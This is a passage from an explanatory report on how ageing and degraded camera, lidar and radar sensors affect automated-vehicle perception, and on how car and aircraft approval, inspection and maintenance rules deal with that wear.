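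If a developer uses the same generator to simulate degradation in the training images and the approval test, a high score may mean that the network has learned how that generator renders dirt. Testing with a different method, such as real mud on a plate, would reveal this, but it would not show how the network reacts to years of natural wear.

Even a correct miss rate for single images would not predict whether a car brakes. Simulated dirt lowers detector scores, but in AAA's track tests a dirty windscreen had little effect on emergency braking.

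Simulation can also test the monitors meant to detect degradation. *Sensor Degradation Detection Algorithm for Automated Driving Systems* describes a project in which researchers simulated degraded lidar, radar and GPS data in a virtual environment. Their algorithm detected the degraded states with 70% accuracy, which they judged too low for use in vehicles. Real sensors would probably make the task harder, because they differ from one another even when new.

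### A small change in the fleet

If the first and third premises are true, the developer knows the correct miss rate for each condition, but the result still depends on how many sensors will be in each condition. The following figures are invented.

| Sensor condition | Objects missed | Share in fleet A | Share in fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1% | 80% | 70% |
| Lightly degraded | 2% | 15% | 15% |
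| Heavily degraded | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| **Whole fleet** | | **1.6% missed** | **2.5% missed** |

For fleet A, the miss rate is 0.80 × 1% + 0.15 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.6%. Fleet B has the same perception model and the same share of lightly degraded sensors, but misses over 50% more objects. If the limit were 2%, the model would pass for fleet A but fail for fleet B.

If the share of lightly degraded sensors stays at 15%, the overall miss rate is (1.15 + 9h)%, where h is the fraction of sensors that are heavily degraded. The miss rate reaches 2% when h is about 0.094. The developer therefore needs to know whether heavily degraded sensors will exceed about 9.4% of the total, years before anyone can count them.

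Data from an older model can help estimate the share of cars with heavily degraded sensors, but the estimate may be imprecise. If technicians inspect a random sample of 200 cars of that model and find 10 with heavily degraded sensors, the true share could be from 2.4% to 9.0% (at 95% confidence). The overall miss rate would then be between 1.4% and 2.0%. The new model may also have a different sensor cover, on which dirt forms a different pattern.

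Counting cars can also give the wrong weights. If the heavily degraded 5% of cars in fleet A are mostly taxis and drive three times as far as the others, they account for almost 14% of the fleet's distance. The fleet's miss rate per kilometre is then about 2.4%.

A dataset should contain many more pedestrians recorded with degraded sensors than the fleet's proportions would give. In a dataset of 1,000 pedestrians with fleet A's proportions, only 50 would appear in heavily degraded data. If the detector missed five of them, its true miss rate in that condition could be anywhere from 3% to 22%. The developer should measure the miss rate in each condition separately, then weight it by that condition's expected share. They can recalculate the total when field data arrive.

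The weighted total should not be the only limit. The owner of a car with heavily degraded sensors drives with a 10% miss rate every day, however few such cars there are. Separate requirements for each condition, as Shahbeigi and colleagues propose, would prevent good results from the many clean cars from masking a dangerous miss rate in the minority.

### Combined faults

A car's performance with one fault at a time is a poor guide to its performance with several. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection*, from which Shahbeigi and colleagues adopted their scheme, lists 30 factors that can degrade a camera's data. It identifies two, obstruction and windscreen distortion, as always present and independent of each other. The study modelled both and ran neural networks on images with each one alone and with both together. The drop in performance with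 both was not simply the sum of the two separate drops.

Two faults that cause no missed detections when tested separately can cause one when combined. Suppose a pedestrian has a contrast of 0.20, and the earlier detector A needs a contrast above 0.15. Dirt multiplies the pedestrian's contrast by 0.80, leaving 0.16, and a blurry windscreen multiplies it by 0.85, leaving 0.17, so the detector finds the pedestrian in both cases. Dirt and blur together reduce the contrast to 0.136, and the detector misses the pedestrian.

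Combined degradations can also do less harm than the sum of their separate effects. If mud hides 30% of pedestrians and blur makes the detector miss 20%, but the mud already hides all of that 20%, the total loss is 30% rather than 50%.

Some components cannot be simulated separately, such as a windscreen and the camera behind it. Wolf and colleagues point out that production tolerances usually make a lens slightly asymmetrical, while a windscreen has different refractive power horizontally and vertically. A simulation that multiplies the average blur of many lenses by the average blur of many windscreens would therefore miss both the best and the worst pairs.

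#### From a list of faults to a set of tests

In 2021, Fleck and colleagues structured their overview of sensor degradation with methods similar to failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers go through a system part by part, list how each part can fail and trace what follows. The overview covers radars, lidars, cameras and other sensors, both outside the car and in the cabin, and includes forms of degradation well beyond the stress tests in use at the time. An FMEA is a good way to avoid missing faults, but it usually handles one failure at a time. Fleck and colleagues warned that effects may have a severe impact in combination, and 30 factors make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

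Shahbeigi and colleagues use a method called situation coverage to identify the combinations of factors. Experts first exclude the factors that only slow down or interrupt the stream of frames, and note which of the remaining factors depend on each other. A computer then lists all combinations of states within each group of factors and removes the contradictory ones.

Removing contradictory combinations shortens the list by only a quarter, from about 107 million to 81 million. The states in the "usage" group allow 144 combinations, and excluding those in which an impact leaves the sensor in place gives exactly the published 108. The other four groups lose none. Shahbeigi and colleagues also note that scratches occur together with obstructions, but one of their published combinations has a light scratch and no obstruction. That combination is realistic because a washed lens can still be scratched,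 so a rule excluding scratches without obstructions would have removed a condition worth testing.

Software testers often handle such lists with pairwise testing, in which they choose a small set of combinations that includes every pair of states at least once. For the 22 factors in this scheme, fewer than 20 combinations are enough. The set would include the pair of dirt and windscreen blur that made detector A fail, although a third fault in the same test could make the cause harder to identify. Pairwise testing could miss a failure that occurs only when three particular faults are combined, and it treats common and very rare pairs alike. A developer could therefore start with pairwise tests and add the combinations that are common in fleet data.

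#### Sensors that degrade together

Possenti and colleagues' toolkit applies at most one fault to each frame. Its synergistic routines are a partial exception because they combine causes, such as a broken lens with condensation. The researchers derived these combinations from the list of single faults, not from damaged sensors. The toolkit also handles camera, lidar and radar data separately, so a tester simulating salt on all three sensors has to coordinate the faults.

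The risk depends strongly on whether a car's sensors degrade together. If 5% of cameras and 5% of radars are heavily degraded, independently of each other, 0.25% of cars have both problems. If the same winter salt causes all the cases, that share could be 5%, or 20 times as high. For a car that can brake as long as either sensor works, the share with both sensors degraded matters more than the condition of the average sensor.

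Zendel and colleagues examined how often cameras and lidars have problems at the same time. Five experts compiled 136 lidar hazards and linked each to a known hazard for stereo cameras. The team then used classifiers to search about 41,000 frames from A2D2, Audi's public driving dataset, for three kinds of camera problem. People checked the lidar data in the 3,455 flagged frames.

| Camera problem | Frames flagged | Lidar also degraded | Of these, strongly degraded |
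|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 2,691 | 228 (8%) | 4 |
| Particles in the air | 639 | 426 (67%) | 181 |
| Underexposure | 125 | 52 (42%) | 14 |

Many of the particle cases were spray from cars on wet motorways, where the lidar lost points from the road and from other vehicles. Most overexposed frames showed a bright sky, which does not affect a lidar. Whether a lidar can back up a camera therefore depends on what has impaired the camera. These frames show weather and lighting rather than aged sensors. The team did not check the lidar in unflagged frames, so the table does not show how much more often the lidar had problems when the camera did.

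Simulations that add faults to public recordings may also start from cleaner data than a car's own software receives. The point clouds in A2D2, for example, were filtered before release.

### Comparing simulated and naturally aged sensors

Properly validating simulated degradation would require recordings of the same scenes from naturally aged and new sensors. For example, engineers could mount an uncleaned camera from a ten-year-old car beside a new one of the same model and drive both through traffic. They would then simulate the old camera's measured degradation on copies of the new camera's images, and run the perception model on the old camera's images, the new camera's images and the simulated ones.

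Real and simulated degradation have to be compared object by object. Suppose that, out of 10,000 pedestrians, the model misses 100 with the new camera, 200 with the old one and 200 with the simulation. The last two totals match, but if only 60 pedestrians appear in both groups of 200, the simulation has not reproduced the situations that cause the errors. It would then predict the wrong number of misses for a fleet that drives more at night or in low sun.

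Two new cameras also disagree about some pedestrians, because no two units are identical and each views the scene from a slightly different position. A second new camera would show how much disagreement is normal. The old sensors should come from many cars, since 500 pedestrians from each of 20 cars reveal more about ageing than 10,000 from one. Developers should not see the data from some of these cars until the end, so that they cannot adjust the simulation to fit it.

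Misalignment has to be measured before anyone removes the sensor from its mounting. The windscreen or bumper should stay with its sensor, because together they form one optical or radio system. It may therefore be easier to drive the old car behind or beside a new one, although the views then differ more.

Discarded windscreens would be a cheaper way to start. European garages replace millions of camera-equipped windscreens a year, and engineers could place the undamaged parts of worn ones in front of a test camera. This would preserve real pits and wiper scratches, but the glass would no longer be paired with its original lens. Replaced windscreens are not a random sample, so they could help measure miss rates but not how common wear is.

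Existing datasets provide parts of such a comparison. Uřičář and colleagues cite work by Porav and others that includes paired images, one clear and one with real water drops, which shows that paired recording is possible. WoodScape contains real dirt but no clean versions of its frames. The Graz lidar recordings were made with both clean and contaminated covers, but the contamination was fresh. On the Ingolstadt bench, the same lidar can be measured before and after ageing, but the ageing is artificial. None of these four sources compares a naturally aged sensor with a new one.

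Possenti and colleagues report that few public datasets combine several sensors with labelled faults other than bad weather. They say a fault detector trained on synthetic faults must be validated on real degraded data, and they list calibrating their severity levels as future work.

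## What approval and inspection rules ask of ageing sensors

In Europe and many countries elsewhere, a new car model needs type approval before anyone can sell it. An authority checks the manufacturer's documents and a few new vehicles against a list of regulations. To deal with ageing sensors, these rules can require tests before approval, require the vehicle to detect degradation in service, or require somebody to inspect and repair the vehicle later.

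For ordinary driver assistance, drivers carry much of this burden. UN Regulation 171 covers systems that help to steer and control speed under the driver's supervision. According to its introduction, published on EUR-Lex, drivers remain responsible and must constantly monitor both the surroundings and the system's performance. They may notice the car wandering in its lane, but they cannot see the camera's picture, and they cannot tell what condition the emergency braking is in until the car needs it. Other rules apply when the driver may hand over the driving or when there is no driver.

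### Detection range over a car's lifetime

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The system has primary control, and the driver takes over on request. A United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation, which came into force in January 2021.

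The regulation defines detection range as the distance at which the sensing system can reliably recognise a target, taking account of how its components deteriorate with time and use over the vehicle's lifetime. A distance measured on a new car is therefore not enough. The chapter on sensing also requires the manufacturer to provide evidence that wear and ageing do not reduce the sensors' performance below the required minimum.

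This can force a manufacturer to limit the car's speed from the start. Suppose the car reacts after half a second and brakes at 5 m/s², the rate at which the regulation draws the line between normal and emergency braking. With v in metres per second, it needs a distance of

d = 0.5v + v²/10

to stop, which is about 150 metres from 130 km/h. If its camera recognises a stationary car 190 metres ahead when new and loses 7 metres of range a year, 155 metres remain after five years and 85 after fifteen. For a car meant to last fifteen years, the range that counts is 85 metres, enough to stop from 96 km/h. The manufacturer would have to accept that speed, fit a better camera or use a cover that wears more slowly. The definition gives no number of years, however, and it does not settle whether a manufacturer may assume that owners will replace a worn cover.

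In service, the system has to check itself continuously for failures and check its detection range. As an example, the regulation mentions confirming that the system has detected at least one object at or beyond the declared range since the vehicle started. An aged camera could pass such a check by detecting one white lorry 150 metres ahead, even if it recognised a grey car only from 100 metres.

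The system must also limit its speed to suit the current detection range of its sensors. If haze cuts that range to 110 metres, the same formula gives a maximum speed of about 111 km/h. This graded response suits ageing better than switching off at a fixed limit, but it works only if the system can determine its current range. A single failed sensor counts as a severe failure only if something else also affects safe operation.

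### Driverless vehicles in the EU

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a fixed area or along a fixed route, and for cars that park themselves. It does not cover ordinary family cars with emergency braking. Its most direct clause on ageing requires manufacturers to have processes for managing safety throughout the system's lifetime, and lists "wear and tear of components especially for sensors" as an example.

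The regulation requires a process, but it contains no test with an aged sensor, no limit for haze and no minimum number of years. Several other clauses concern degradation, but each leaves an important choice to the manufacturer.

| Stage | What the regulation requires | What the manufacturer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before approval | Information on sensor positions, mounting angles and the material and finish around each sensor | The tolerances |
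| Before approval | A description of measures against dust, water, ice and temperature | How much dust or ice to allow for |
| In service | Self-diagnosis of faults, and an evaluation of whether the system can still do the whole driving task | How much loss prevents it from doing so |
| Maintenance | A manual with checks and maintenance work | The intervals and limits |
| Periodic inspection | A visible warning signal and, where technically possible, an electronic check of function and software | Which sensor faults trigger the signal |

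The manufacturer must also notify the authority of any change to the sensors or their installation, which leads to a further assessment. This rule covers a factory's switch to thicker bumpers, but it does not cover a body shop spraying a second layer of metallic paint over a radar.

It is unclear whether a hazy sensor cover counts as a fault. The European Commission defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, and a failure as the end of an intended behaviour. Missed detections without a fault, and disturbances such as fog or sunlight, fall under operational safety instead. Haze that every vehicle of a model develops by its fifth year is hardly abnormal, but it also differs from a disturbance such as fog. The duty to evaluate whether the system can still drive probably covers haze either way, since a vehicle that misses pedestrians cannot do the whole driving task.

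The word "lifetime" is also open to interpretation. It means the period during which the driving system is available on the vehicle, so a manufacturer that switched the system off after eight years would not need to show how the sensors perform in year nine. Switching it off on a shuttle with no steering wheel would take the whole vehicle out of service.

#### New sensors in the approval tests

The track tests include stationary cars, crossing pedestrians and vehicles that cut in. The rules specify the tyre pressure and require the manufacturer to document that the system works with any permitted load, but do not specify sensor age. The system only has to be in the condition that the test calls for, such as fault-free or with a particular fault.

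An authority could still ask for a test with a worn sensor cover. The regulation allows it to test any performance requirement, and the manufacturer has to show that perception is adequately robust against faulty sensor data and bad conditions. If the manufacturer simulates the worn cover instead, it has to validate the simulation against physical tests, estimate the uncertainty and add a safety margin. Simulation can support an approval but cannot be its only basis. The authority does not have to ask about haze, so the result probably depends on how much the assessor knows about old sensors.

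Authorities rely so much on documents because proving safety by driving alone is impractical. A footnote suggests that 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in ten million hours, could be an acceptable rate when such vehicles enter the market. To show by driving alone, at 95% confidence, that vehicles with five-year-old sensors meet this target, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours with such sensors and no deaths. Ten thousand vehicles running 3,000 hours a year each would take a year to reach that total, and they would have to be five years old at the start.

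#### What happens after approval

After approval, the manufacturer remains responsible for the system's safety over its lifetime. An authority must also certify the manufacturer's safety management system, including its procedures for dealing with wear. The certificate is valid for at most three years, so a manufacturer that wants to keep it must pass another audit while its first vehicles are still in service.

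Manufacturers must report serious accidents without delay and submit a yearly report on other safety-related events, including maintenance and repair problems. The yearly report must show that the vehicles perform no worse than the authority found when it assessed them before release. This reporting could in principle reveal an ageing problem that the approval tests missed.

However, the yearly figures are totals for each vehicle type, per hour or per kilometre, so they can hide the effect of ageing sensors. Suppose vehicles with clear sensor covers have 2 safety-related events per million kilometres, and those with hazy covers have 6. If hazy vehicles drive 5% of the distance, the overall rate rises from 2.0 to 2.2. If a software update lowers the rate for clear vehicles by 10% in the same year, the overall rate returns to about 2.0, even though hazy vehicles still have more than three times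 as many events per kilometre. Splitting the figures by sensor age would show the difference, but the regulation does not require it.

#### A covered sensor is easier to notice than a hazy one

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added tests for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. It made it possible to approve such cars in unlimited numbers, whereas driverless models approved as a small series may not exceed 1,500 registrations a year in the EU. In one new test, the tester covers the sensors that monitor the vehicle's path while it drives, then uncovers them. In another, the tester interrupts a sensor's data connection. The vehicle must react safely in both tests.

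Both tests create a sudden, complete loss, whereas a camera behind a hazy cover still delivers a full picture at the normal frame rate.

A third test unintentionally comes closer to simulating haze. The tester places hard-to-detect objects in the vehicle's path, such as ones with low contrast against the background. To a clean camera, these can look as faint as an ordinary pedestrian does through a hazy cover. A vehicle that stops for them when new has some margin for haze that develops later. The test does not include the glare that a hazy cover produces in low sun, and its description does not specify how low a contrast the vehicle must handle.

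### The pending UN rules for automated driving

The UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A United Nations (2026) notification dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to the draft, numbered Regulation 185. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

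The new rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

For ageing sensors, this approach has an advantage over a fixed list of tests. If a manufacturer claims that a camera detects pedestrians at 80 metres, an assessor can ask for evidence that it will still do so in year ten, without waiting years for a committee to agree on a standard aged camera. But a manufacturer that has never considered haze may write a convincing argument that omits it, and two authorities may accept different evidence for the same claim. Detailed guidance could reduce these risks. In September 2026, GlobalAutoRegs recorded that the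 responsible UN working party was reviewing a guidance and interpretation document.

A parallel global technical regulation serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it requires virtual, track and road tests before release, then monitoring and reporting over the life of the vehicles. Because regulators in these countries don't approve vehicles before sale, they rely mainly on later investigations, such as NHTSA's into Tesla's camera monitor.

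### Two ISO standards

Manufacturers usually base such safety arguments on standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The European Commission requires the people who assess driverless vehicles to be competent in an earlier version of ISO 21448, but it does not require manufacturers to follow the standard.

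ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Manufacturers use it to identify weaknesses in a function and the "triggering conditions" that expose them. For example, a detector's need for strong contrast is a weakness, and low sun shining through a pitted windscreen can expose it. The standard's suggested methods for verifying sensors include testing the effects of ageing, for instance by accelerated ageing. Under the standard, manufacturers should also watch for new triggering conditions after release.

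ISO 26262 covers broken parts and ISO 21448 covers triggering conditions, so gradual ageing can fall between the two standards. Engineers who handle faults may consider a weakened laser still within its specification, while those who handle triggering conditions may assume the sensor meets its data sheet. A company can close this gap by making one team responsible for the sensor's condition over its whole life.

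ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies these ideas to machine learning. It calls for safety requirements specific to datasets, including how well they represent the conditions of use, and it covers monitoring and updates during operation. A developer who includes a five-year-old sensor cover among those conditions has to collect or simulate data for it. If the conditions include only roads, weather and traffic, the dataset can appear complete without containing any data from an old sensor.

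### What an inspector can measure

EU law requires ordinary cars to pass a roadworthiness test four years after registration and every two years after that, although countries may test more often. In April 2025, the European Commission proposed yearly tests for cars and vans over ten years old, and electronic checks of safety systems such as driver assistance. The Council, which represents national governments, rejected the yearly tests in its December 2025 position. It then had to agree on a text with the European Parliament before any change could become law.

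An inspector can plug a reader into the car's diagnostic socket and retrieve fault codes, software versions and sometimes the date of the last calibration. For driverless vehicles, the European Commission requires manufacturers to make it possible to look at the warning signal after switching the vehicle on and, where the technology allows, to verify function and software integrity electronically. A UN group on periodic inspection is preparing similar electronic checks. GlobalAutoRegs describes the group's proposal on diagnostic devices as "99% ready" and reports that the group has discussed how to inspect automated vehicles.

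Electronic checks are good at finding a missing software update or a fault that a garage has ignored, but not at finding haze that the car's own monitor has missed.

A simple optical test could detect haze on a camera cover. The inspector would put a black and white board in front of the car and read the brightness of both halves from the camera. Suppose a clear camera gives 200 for white and 20 for black, a contrast of (200 − 20)/(200 + 20) = 0.82. In an evenly lit hall, a hazy cover that passes 80% of the light and adds 5 units of stray light changes these values to 165 and 21, and the contrast to 0.77. Uneven lighting could hide a difference that small. If the inspector also shines a lamp at the cover from one side and the stray light rises to 50 units, the values become 210 and 66, and the contrast falls to 0.52.

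Such a test would be much harder than checking a software version, because manufacturers would have to give inspectors access to raw brightness values and someone would have to set a limit for each camera.

### What differs on an aircraft

Sensors on aircraft face harsher conditions than those on cars. At 250 knots (about 130 metres per second), a raindrop hits a camera window with almost 19 times the energy it would at 108 km/h, so rain alone can wear away a coating or soft plastic. Aircraft hit insects mainly during take-off and landing, because most insects fly near the ground. A camera that guides landings can therefore get dirty during take-off and need a clear view half an hour later. De-icing fluid can also leave a film on the window.

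The air outside an airliner may be 30 °C on the runway and −55 °C at cruising altitude. An unheated window on an airliner that makes six flights a day goes through about 2,000 of these temperature cycles a year, while a car usually goes through one smaller cycle a day. Engines and propellers add vibration, and hot pixels build up faster at altitude.

Equipment makers test for many of these conditions before approval. DO-160, a widely used standard for airborne equipment, includes procedures for temperature changes, vibration, water, sand and dust, salt fog, ice and contact with fluids such as de-icer. During or after exposure, the equipment has to meet its own performance standard. A camera with a hazy window can pass if that standard only requires pictures at the right frame rate and sets no limit for contrast or stray light.

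Aviation's larger advantage is maintenance. A company that seeks approval for an aircraft or a major modification must supply instructions for keeping it airworthy, including what to inspect, how often and when to replace parts. Airlines inspect their aircraft on a schedule, authorised staff sign for the work, and records show which parts they fitted and when. An airliner that flies ten hours a day reaches a 500-hour inspection after 50 days, while a car in the EU may go four years before anyone has to look at its sensors.

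If a problem affects many aircraft, the authority can issue an airworthiness directive requiring inspections or repairs by a deadline. An aircraft that has not complied by then may not fly. Car recalls are weaker because in many countries the owner can ignore the recall notice and keep driving.

### Machine learning in aircraft approval

Traditional software assurance traces each line of code to a requirement, which does not work for a neural network's learned weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean examined alternatives in two reports, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, published in 2020 and 2021. The first report used a network that locates a runway in camera images, and the second used one that detects other aircraft.

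The reports draw on statistical learning theory, which can limit how far a test result is likely to be from a network's true error rate. In the simplest version, with a network that is fixed before the test, the difference is at most

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

with probability 1 − δ, where n is the number of independent test images. For 10,000 images and δ = 5%, this is 1.4 percentage points.

The guarantee applies only if images in service come from the same distribution as the test images. If all 10,000 test images were taken through new windows, it does not apply to a network that receives images through a hazy one. Engineers still have to decide which properties of the sensor the test data must represent.

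Under EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning, a company seeking approval has to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that its data are complete and representative of those conditions, and monitor whether inputs in service stay within the expected range and distribution. It also has to plan which data to record for assessing safety after approval. In November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, as a step from guidance towards regulatory material.

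As in cars, this monitoring can react to a change of scene, such as an unfamiliar snowy airport, as well as to haze. An engineer can use the maintenance record to check whether the alarms began on one aircraft or on every aircraft that landed there.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a common process for developing machine learning in aviation, named ARP6983 and ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025. Such a standard can give companies an accepted way to document their data and training, but they can rely on it for approval only once an authority recognises it.

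The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worked with Daedalean on *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2022), which examines how a camera and a neural network could guide a small aircraft to a runway when other navigation fails. It is research and does not require anyone to test aged cameras. A company that wanted to sell such a system would have to agree with the FAA on how to show that it is safe, and supply maintenance instructions for the camera.

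### A hazy cover after five years

Suppose a forward camera looks through a plastic cover that sunlight, grit and cleaning have made hazy over five years. The haze affects the picture as the dirt did in the earlier calculation, but washing does not remove it. The camera still works, and its software has detected no fault. The table shows the duties that apply if the camera is fitted to a car with automated lane keeping, a driverless shuttle in the EU or an airliner with an approved camera-based landing system.

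| Vehicle | Who must have tested for it? | Who must notice it? | Who must act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping car | The manufacturer must have evidence that the detection range lasts | The system, by checking its own range | The system slows down or hands over to the driver |
| Driverless shuttle | The manufacturer must have a process for sensor wear, but no set test | The system, and staff who follow the manual | The system stops if it cannot drive safely; the operator arranges repairs |
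| Airliner | The company that obtained approval, within the conditions it agreed with the authority | Maintenance staff, and the input monitor if there is one | The airline, before further use if the haze exceeds the limit |

The duty before approval is clearest for the lane-keeping car, because the manufacturer has to allow for ageing in the range it declares. If the manufacturer tested covers that had aged for the equivalent of fifteen years, five years of haze should leave plenty of range. If it aged them under lamps but without grit, the tests may overstate the remaining range, and the self-check becomes the main protection. The haze is worst when the sun is low, for perhaps half an hour a day, so passing the self-check at noon is little evidence that the range will be adequate on the drive home.

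Once the driver takes over, the lane-keeping rules no longer protect anyone from the effects of haze on the camera cover. Emergency braking may use the same camera, and the driver would have to notice that the haze had weakened the braking function. The car passed its first compulsory inspection in year four, when the cover was clearer, and the next is due in year six. If the car has stored no fault code, the inspector may pass it again.

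Whether haze on the shuttle's sensor cover is dealt with depends largely on the manual. The manufacturer could tell the operator to replace the cover every three years or to measure its haze every six months, and either instruction would solve the problem if the operator followed it. If the manufacturer writes only "check sensors for dirt and damage", a worker who follows that instruction will wipe the cover, find no crack and return the shuttle to service without measuring the haze.

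The airliner's maintenance instructions can be just as vague. An engineer told to "inspect window for damage" has to judge haze by eye, perhaps in a dim hangar where it hardly shows. The schedule still ensures that someone looks at the window many times in five years, and pilots can record in the aircraft's log that the system is finding runways late. The airline must then deal with the entry before the next flight or defer it under approved rules, for instance by not using the camera system for landings.

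Replacing a sensor's cover also differs between aircraft and cars. An airline has to fit an approved part with documents showing where it came from. A car owner can often choose a cheaper cover of unknown optical quality, and a small garage may fit it without recalibrating the camera. The airline's records also show how many hours the old window lasted. If several airlines send these records and their worn windows to the manufacturer, it can measure haze against flight hours and shorten the replacement interval. A car's old cover is usually thrown away before anyone measures how it aged.
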